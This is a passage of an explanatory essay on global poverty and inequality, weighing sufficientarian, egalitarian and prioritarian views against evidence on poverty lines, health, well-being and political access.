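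But Kraay's result describes what happened, and inequality within most countries changes slowly, so changes in inequality could hardly have explained much. The result doesn't show what a large change would do. In "How Much Does Reducing Inequality Matter for Global Poverty?" (2022), Christoph Lakner and three colleagues projected that 7.4 per cent of the world would be extremely poor in 2030, by the $1.90 line then in force, if countries grew as forecast and their inequality stayed the same. If each country's Gini coefficient fell by 1 per cent a year, the rate would be about 6.3 per cent, with 89 million fewer people in poverty. In their projections, this reduced poverty more than adding a percentage point to every country's annual growth.

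That comparison depends on treating the two changes as equally difficult. The first would lower a Gini of 0.40 to about 0.36 over eleven years. Achieving either that or an extra point of growth in every country at once would be remarkable, but the projections show that neither would be nearly enough. In Fabre's projections, even growth of 7 per cent a year in every country from 2022 would leave 2 to 3 per cent of the world below $2.15 in 2030.

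The World Bank also reports that average consumption among the extremely poor rose by only 10 per cent between 1990 and 2026, while the world average rose by about 70 per cent. The 10 per cent figure doesn't measure how much the people who were poor in 1990 have gained, because anyone who passes $3 a day leaves the group. The group's average therefore can't exceed $3 however many people escape, and it can even fall when those nearest the line cross it. But people who are poor today are about as badly off as the poor of 1990 were, and the gap between them and the average person has grown from about $11 a day to $20. Egalitarians can regret that gap, while sufficientarians will care more that about 1.5 billion fewer people are below the line.

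### How much would be enough for everyone

Whether the world consumes enough to end poverty by redistribution depends on where the line is drawn. About 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, the typical poverty line in upper-middle-income countries. World consumption averages $22 a day per person, so an equal split would put everyone above that line. But it would leave everyone below the US poverty line of about $27.10 and the World Bank's prosperity standard of $28.

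Even this depends on how we measure the total. Fabre notes that household consumption in countries' national accounts is 44 per cent higher than in the surveys, partly because surveys miss much of what the rich spend. If we raise the average by that much, it comes to almost $32, and the shortage disappears.

The choice of poverty line can also change the conclusion about a single country. Fabre uses Michalis Moatsos's estimates of what the cheapest adequate diet and a few other basics cost in each country, and finds that 14 countries would have an average below that level in 2030. Angola appears to be one of them, although a tax of 11 per cent on consumption above $6.85 would bring everyone there to $2.15.

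Some researchers ask what goods a decent life requires instead of setting a poverty line in money. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan did so in "How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?" (2024). Their list includes a nutritious diet, modern housing, health care, schooling, transport, a refrigerator, a washing machine and phones. They estimated that providing all this to 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world now uses. They argue that poor countries should produce more of these goods, rich countries should cut production that is less necessary, and governments should guarantee everyone access to the goods on the list.

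Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, had reached a very different conclusion in 2021. He set the line at $30 a day and estimated that world output would have to grow about fivefold for every poorer country to become as rich and as equal as Denmark. The estimates differ so much partly because Roser counted incomes, including everything Danes buy beyond necessities, while Hickel and Sullivan counted a fixed set of goods that reach people directly.

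Their estimate is stronger evidence that the planet has enough energy and materials for everyone to live decently than that the world could achieve this at its present level of output. It assumes efficient technology and almost no waste on people who already have enough. It also takes little account of labour. Even if less steel went into yachts, Burundi would need years to train more nurses. The economist Branko Milanovic objected to similar proposals on political grounds, arguing that ending poverty while holding world output fixed would mean large cuts for most people in rich countries. Hickel and Sullivan would answer that people need less private income when housing, transport and health care are public, but they would still have to persuade those people to accept the exchange.

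The same disagreement has reached the United Nations, where a roadmap presented to the Human Rights Council in June 2026 rejects the belief that output must rise before poverty can fall, as the Third World Network reports. The World Bank calls growth necessary but not sufficient. Either view can be right, depending on whether it is applied to the world or to a single country. The world doesn't need more output to bring everyone to $3 a day, but Madagascar does unless it gets help from abroad. The Bank estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5 per cent to global emissions, so the environmental case against growth is weak at this poverty line, though much stronger against a fivefold increase in output.

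### Sen and Townsend on what poverty is

The British sociologist Peter Townsend rejected poverty lines based on bare subsistence. In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), he argued that people are poor when they lack the resources for the diet, activities and living conditions that are customary in their society. In the late 1960s, his team interviewed about 2,000 households about things such as holidays, refrigerators and having friends in for a meal. Poorer households went without more of these things, and the number they lacked seemed to rise sharply below a certain income. Townsend took that income to be an objective poverty line.

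The economist David Piachaud objected that some people go without a cooked breakfast, another item on the list, because they don't want one. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley dealt with this problem in *Poor Britain* (1985) by asking the public which things were necessities and counting only people who lacked them because they couldn't afford them.

Amartya Sen raised a more basic objection in "Poor, Relatively Speaking" (1983). If poverty is only a matter of having less than others, a disaster that impoverishes everyone equally doesn't increase it. The line many governments use, 60 per cent of median income, has this problem. Suppose the median is $20 a day, so the line is $12 and someone on $11 is poor. If a recession cuts the median to $16 and this person's income to $10, the line falls to $9.60 and the person no longer counts as poor. Sen thought that any sound idea of poverty must have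 an absolute core, because people who are starving are poor whatever others have.

Sen nevertheless agreed that people in rich societies need more money to avoid poverty. He cited Adam Smith's remark that the ancient Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a day-labourer in Smith's time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Both the Greek and the labourer need to be able to appear in public without shame, but this costs the labourer more. For Sen, then, poverty is an absolute lack of capability, but avoiding it can require different amounts of goods in different places.

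Townsend replied in 1985 that even the need for food is partly social, since it depends on the work people do and on what their society expects them to eat and to offer guests. He thought Sen's absolute core was too close to the old idea of subsistence. Sen answered that he had never meant a fixed list of biological needs. What a person must be able to do can vary between societies, but the judgment is still absolute if we ask whether the person can do it rather than whether they can do less than others.

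In practice the two views often recommend similar lines. The World Bank has published a mixed measure that follows the same reasoning. Its line is the international poverty line or, if higher, a small fixed sum plus half the country's median. The fixed sum covers needs that don't depend on how other people live, and the rest rises with what is normal in that country. But national lines, such as $2.59 a day in Ethiopia and $27.10 in the United States, aren't a reliable measure of how fast the cost of taking part in society rises, because they also reflect what each government is willing to treat as its responsibility.

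A poverty line that rises with the median makes it harder to separate sufficiency from equality. In the distribution (12, 15, 40, 93), everyone has enough if the threshold is fixed at 10. But if taking part in society costs 3 units plus half the median, the median of 27.5 puts the threshold at 16.75, and two people have too little. Sufficientarians then have a reason to object to the distribution, and may support the same transfers as egalitarians.

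Now suppose that the person at 40 falls to 20 and nobody else's income changes. The median drops to 17.5 and the threshold to 11.75, so the people at 12 and 15 have enough. Sufficientarians who accept the formula must find something good in this loss. It isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense if the two poorer people really can now take part in things they were shut out of. But they are unlikely to gain this as soon as their neighbour becomes poorer, since customs and prices take time to adjust. A relative line is a rough guide to what people can do, and it is least accurate when incomes fall.

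The threshold also doesn't depend on how much the richest person has. If the 93 became 930, the median and the threshold would stay the same. Sen gave an extreme case in which some people can buy two Cadillacs a day and another person can buy only one. Everyone in this case has enough, and Sen denied that the person with one Cadillac a day is poor. Egalitarians can agree with him and still think the division unfair.

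## Studies of what inequality does to people who have enough

Someone who can buy only one Cadillac a day has plenty of money, but a neighbour who can buy two can outbid them for a house and may have more say in who runs the town. People can object to a gap for reasons like these without thinking it bad in itself. Researchers can check some of these objections, because they depend on what the gap does, but nobody can check the claim that the gap in Parfit's Divided World is bad.

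### Domination, stigma and unfair competition

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, collects objections to inequality from Rawls, Nagel and T. M. Scanlon. Inequality can make the people at the bottom seem inferior, both to themselves and to others. It can give some people power over others, weaken self-respect, make people servile and destroy the fellow feeling between citizens. O'Neill calls a view based on any of these reasons non-intrinsic egalitarianism. He thinks it explains why inequality is a serious evil, whereas the claim that gaps are bad in themselves makes equality look like a merely arithmetical goal.

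Such a view values equal shares only for their effects, but O'Neill argues that it is still egalitarian because those effects are themselves a matter of equality. A utilitarian who favours equal incomes because poor people get more out of extra money wants to maximise well-being, whereas someone who wants to end servility wants people to live together as equals.

Egalitarians of this kind have no objection to the Divided World, where neither half can dominate or look down on the other. Levelling down is also less of a problem for them, because if a disaster ruins the rich and so frees the poor from their power, the poor have gained something. If the gap never gave anyone power or status over anyone else, these egalitarians see nothing good in closing it. But they can't explain why Temkin would cover the $20 bill for Becky, unless Andrea's luck affects how the sisters regard each other.

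Elizabeth Anderson argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that everyone should have what they need to take part in society as an equal, and that income gaps above that level are much less troubling. This puts her close to the sufficientarians about goods, but her reason is egalitarian. How large a gap she can tolerate depends on what a society of equals requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some relational egalitarians require that people actually treat each other as equals, and others that nobody has the power to subordinate anyone else. A billionaire who could ruin a town but never would is a problem only on the second view.

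Scanlon adds that some procedures are fair only if people enter them on roughly equal terms. An election isn't fair if one candidate can buy all the advertising, even if the other lives comfortably.

### Goods whose value depends on what others have

Competition matters most for positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). How much a positional good is worth to you depends on how much of it others have. Status is the purest example, because one person can rank higher only if someone else ranks lower.

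Schooling is partly a positional good, one whose value to you depends on how much others have. Suppose Ann has 12 years of it and Ben has 14, and an employer with one vacancy hires whoever has more. Giving both of them two more years wouldn't change Ann's chances, but if Ben had 12 years, she would have an even chance. Taking schooling away from Ben therefore isn't levelling down in Parfit's sense, because Ann gains, as the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift pointed out in 2006. It would still be a bad policy, since Ben would know less and be less useful to everyone who relies on his work. We could help Ann with less harm by making the employer hire on some other basis.

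Whether Ann has enough schooling depends on what it is for. The amount she needs to follow a political argument may be fixed, but the amount she needs to compete for the job depends on how much Ben has. Frankfurt conceded that how much is enough for one person can depend in this way on how much others have. This is consistent with his view, because the comparison only helps to work out what Ann needs. But it weakens his complaint that comparing ourselves with others distracts us from our own needs, because Ann can't know whether she has enough schooling for the job without finding out how much Ben has.

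When goods are positional, gains by the very rich can also affect other people, even though they don't change a poverty line based on median income. If the person at 93 in (12, 15, 40, 93) rises to 930, the median stays the same, but the person at 40 may be outbid for the only house with a view. How far this supports egalitarians depends on how much of what people care about is positional. Houses in sought-after places, good lawyers and political influence are at least partly positional, but warm coats and vaccines mostly aren't.

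### Health and trust in rich countries

The best-known evidence that inequality harms whole societies comes from the British epidemiologists Wilkinson and Pickett, who presented it in *Income Inequality and Social Dysfunction* (2009) and made it famous in their book *The Spirit Level*. They compared 23 rich countries, measuring inequality as the ratio of the richest fifth's income to the poorest fifth's. In the table below, a correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.

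| Outcome | Correlation with inequality | Correlation with average income |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Life expectancy | −0.44 | 0.01 |
| Homicides | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Teenage births | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Index of ten problems | 0.87 | −0.05 |

Not every problem fits the pattern. Smoking, suicide, alcohol abuse and property crime showed no relationship with inequality.

Wilkinson and Pickett point out that within each rich country, people live longer the richer they are, all the way up the scale. Yet some rich countries have almost twice the average income of others and no higher life expectancy. They infer that rank matters rather than living standards, and that low rank harms people through chronic stress. In one experiment, researchers changed the rank of captive macaques by moving them between groups while keeping their food and housing the same. The animals that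 lost rank developed clogged arteries much faster.

They also argue that inequality harms nearly everyone. Men of working age died at lower rates in Sweden than in England and Wales in every occupational class, including the highest. Life expectancy differs by three or four years between rich countries. If inequality shortened only the lives of the poorest tenth, they would have to die 30 or 40 years earlier in the most unequal countries to produce that gap. This calculation assumes that inequality causes the whole gap, which critics dispute. Sweden also differs from England in many ways besides income.

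The sociologist Peter Saunders objected in *Beware False Prophets* (2010) that a few unusual countries produce many of these correlations. With only about twenty countries in the comparison, the United States at one end and Japan and Scandinavia at the other strongly influence the result. *Does income inequality cause health and social problems?* (Rowlingson 2011), an independent review for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, found general agreement that inequality and social problems go together, but less agreement that one causes the other. Some rigorous studies had found an independent effect of inequality, though it looked statistically small.

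The evidence on trust has a similar weakness. Deveaux (2017), in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality’s Harms*, cites a study of 48,641 adults in 33 countries, which found less trust in more unequal countries after adjusting for average income. But people who trust their fellow citizens may also be more willing to pay for a welfare state, so trust may produce equality as well as result from it. Yang and Konrath (2023), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between economic inequality*, combined 100 studies of how inequality relates to helping and generosity, and found relationships ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive.

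### Low income or unequal income

An unequal country can have worse health than an equal one even if income gaps themselves harm nobody. Suppose life expectancy is 70 for people with an income of 10, 78 for people with 20 and 80 for people with 30, whatever anyone else earns.

| Country | Income of the poorer half | Income of the richer half | Average income | Average life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
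| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 78 |
| Unequal | 10 | 30 | 20 | 75 |

Suppose two countries have the same average income, and life expectancy is three years lower in the more unequal one only because extra money does more for the health of the poor than of the rich. Adjusting for average income doesn't remove the difference, because the averages are the same. To find out whether inequality itself harms health, researchers have to compare people with the same income in more and less equal places.

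Shimonovich, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self‐Rated Health and All‐Cause Mortality*, pooled studies that adjusted for each person's income, education or occupation. They report effects for a rise of 0.05 in the Gini coefficient, about the increase in the United States between 1979 and 1990. In 38 studies with 2.9 million people, the odds of rating one's health as poor rose by 6 per cent, or about one more person in every hundred. In 14 studies with 10.7 million people, the risk of dying rose by 2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 4 per cent). In England that would mean about 944 deaths a year per 100,000 people rather than 925.

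An increase of that size would still matter if inequality caused it, since it comes to roughly 10,000 deaths a year in a population of 56 million. But Shimonovich and colleagues rated half of the mortality studies, and most of the others, at serious risk of bias or worse, usually because the studies hadn't adjusted fully for people's circumstances. They concluded that the evidence can't support a causal claim. Pickett and Wilkinson (2015), in *Income inequality and health*, had used similar criteria and concluded that inequality probably causes worse health.

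Wilkinson and Pickett object that adjusting for individual income can hide part of the effect of inequality. An income of 20 buys the same food anywhere, but it also gives a person a certain rank. If low rank harms health, the adjustment will count some of that harm as an effect of low income. This is a fair criticism of any study within a single society. But they also claim that inequality harms people at nearly every income, and that harm should still appear after the adjustment.

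Sweden came close to assigning people to unequal societies at random when it settled refugees in different municipalities between 1987 and 1994. In a study of these refugees, a rise of 0.05 in the local Gini coefficient went with a 4 per cent lower risk of death, but the estimate is too imprecise to show a benefit, with an interval from 13 per cent lower to 15 per cent higher. It also concerns gaps within municipalities, whereas Wilkinson and Pickett think that gaps across a whole country matter most. The Equality Trust, which campaigns against inequality, cites other research in which migrants to more equal countries had better health than migrants to less equal ones. Those migrants may have chosen where to go, and healthier people may have chosen different countries from less healthy people.

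### Happiness and mental health

In November 2025 the journal *Nature* published the largest review yet of inequality, well-being and mental health. Its lead author, the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet, had been convinced by *The Spirit Level* and set out to study the effects it described. The LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026) reports that Sommet and four colleagues combined 168 studies of more than 11 million people. Earlier reviews had covered 9 to 24 studies. Sommet's team also asked researchers for unpublished results, since journals seldom accept studies that find no effect.

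People in more unequal places were no less happy or satisfied with their lives on average. The effect was statistically equivalent to zero, which is a stronger result than failing to detect one. Some studies found worse mental health in unequal places, but small studies with large effects were over-represented among them, and correcting for this left almost no relationship. About 80 per cent of the studies had a high risk of bias, but an analysis of the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed some two million people in more than 150 countries, gave the same result.

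According to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026), greater inequality went with lower well-being where inflation was high, but with higher well-being where inflation was low. Greater inequality also went with worse mental health in studies where average income was lower. The researchers conclude that inequality amplifies other problems, such as poverty, but isn't a root cause of unhappiness. The inflation and income patterns come from comparing studies with one another, so they are less certain than the main result.

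*Gender differences in the effects of economic inequality on mental conditions* (Kalinowski and Rössler, 2026), a smaller review of 21 studies from high-income countries, separates people's own position from the inequality around them. The odds of poor mental health were about 70 per cent higher for people with lower incomes, mostly in comparisons of the lowest and highest income groups. The Gini coefficient had no overall relationship with mental health, but this result is based on only nine estimates, and in one analysis women seemed to fare worse in more unequal places. Part of the link between low income and poor mental health may run the other way, because mental illness can lead people to lose their jobs.

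*Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that how unequal people believed their society to be predicted well-being more strongly than measured inequality did. This could mean that the statistics leave out gaps that people care about, but unhappy people may also be quicker to see their society as unfair.

None of these results answers the objections to domination and stigma. Someone who has got used to deferring to an employer may report a satisfactory life, and O'Neill could still say that the two don't live as equals. The results do count against the argument that we should reduce inequality because it makes people unhappy.

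### Money and access to politicians

Political influence is easier to study by experiment. For a paper published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that was requesting meetings with 191 congressional offices in the United States. The attendees were all constituents who had donated to political campaigns. The organisation told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers were three to four times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

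Because the offices that knew were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to donors being better informed or better connected. The experiment shows that money buys access, but not that it changes votes. In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared surveys on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government did. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, they found that the wishes of people with average incomes had almost no effect. Critics replied that affluent and average-income people agreed about most proposals, and that when they disagreed the affluent won only slightly more often.

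Frankfurt accepted that we may have to limit inequality to protect democracy. He would add that we can protect democracy directly, for instance by capping donations. A cap would deal with the advantage that Kalla and Broockman found, but rich people can also own newspapers, fund research institutes and threaten to move their businesses. The more ways they have to gain influence, the harder it is to protect democracy without reducing inequality.

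### Two readings of the evidence

Deveaux argues that the evidence undermines the negative thesis, that gaps don't matter once everyone has enough. Inequality seems to harm even people well above any poverty line, and some of its harms, such as loss of trust, affect society as a whole. If it harmed only the poor, sufficientarians could say that the real problem was poverty.

Her best example is a pair of studies of British civil servants. The first, which began in 1967, followed more than 18,000 of them. None of the men was poor, but those in the lower grades had three times the rate of heart disease of those in the top grade. Smoking, obesity and similar factors explained only about a third of the differences in deaths. The researchers blamed stress and a lack of control over work.

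If they are right, narrowing pay gaps would help only if it also changed how people work. Deveaux thinks it is artificial to separate the two, because steep hierarchies and powerless jobs are part of high inequality in capitalist countries. But in Sweden, where pay gaps are narrower, men in lower occupational classes still died at higher rates, though the difference was smaller than in England and Wales. The civil service studies show that position matters to the health of people who aren't poor, but not that wider income gaps make everyone's health worse.

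Nielsen, in *Why health inequality is not good enough*, reads the same kind of health evidence as support for sufficientarianism. In his example, Mildred comes from a wealthy, educated family and Meagan from a poor one, and Meagan's prospects of good health are much worse. Nielsen points out that the statistics describe groups, so Meagan may turn out healthier than Mildred. He thinks the injustice is that Meagan's background gives her a higher risk of falling below good enough health.

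Suppose the risk of serious illness is 20 per cent for people like Meagan and 10 per cent for people like Mildred. Nielsen's view explains why raising Mildred's risk to 20 per cent would improve nothing, and why the gap would trouble us much less if the risks were 0.2 and 0.1 per cent. Prioritarians can explain both judgments too, because illness makes people badly off. But if someone must face a 20 per cent risk, it also seems unfair that it should always be the people born poor. Egalitarians about opportunity can easily explain this judgment, while Nielsen's view does not.

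The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because "enough" refers to different things in each. Deveaux's civil servants have enough money, but those with heart disease don't have enough health. A sufficientarian who sets thresholds for health, as Nielsen does, can count them as people who need help. This is harder on Frankfurt's version, which concerns money. The next table sets out what a supporter of each view should conclude from four of the findings, if they are sound.

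| Finding | Egalitarianism | Prioritarianism | Sufficientarianism with the negative thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality doesn't lower average well-being | Loses one supporting reason; objections to unfairness and domination remain | Still favours transfers that help the worse off | Still favours transfers to people below the threshold |
| Inequality worsens mental health where incomes are low | Gains a reason to narrow gaps | Gains a strong reason, since the people harmed are badly off | Gains a strong reason if they are below the threshold |
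| Inequality slightly raises death rates at every income | Gains a reason to narrow gaps | Gains a reason, stronger for harm to the worse off | Gains a reason only if the threshold covers health |
| Donors get more access to politicians | Objects to the unequal power itself | Objects if the resulting decisions make people worse off | Objects if having enough includes a political voice |

The findings are most relevant to Deveaux's practical claim that large gaps do so much damage in real societies that the negative thesis is of little use there. The evidence on political access partly supports her, but the most careful reviews of health and happiness don't show the widespread harm she describes.

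If better studies did find such harm, defenders of the negative thesis would face a harder choice than they do over Crisp's wine. Suppose that in (12, 15, 40, 93) the wealth of the richest person makes life more stressful for the other three, and that a tax lowering the 93 to 87 would raise the others to 13, 16 and 41. A prioritarian who adds up square roots would support the tax, because the three gains of 1 to poorer people outweigh the loss of 6. A utilitarian would oppose it, because total well-being falls by 3. Frankfurt, with a threshold of 10, would have no distributive reason to favour it, although it would improve the lives of three of the four people.
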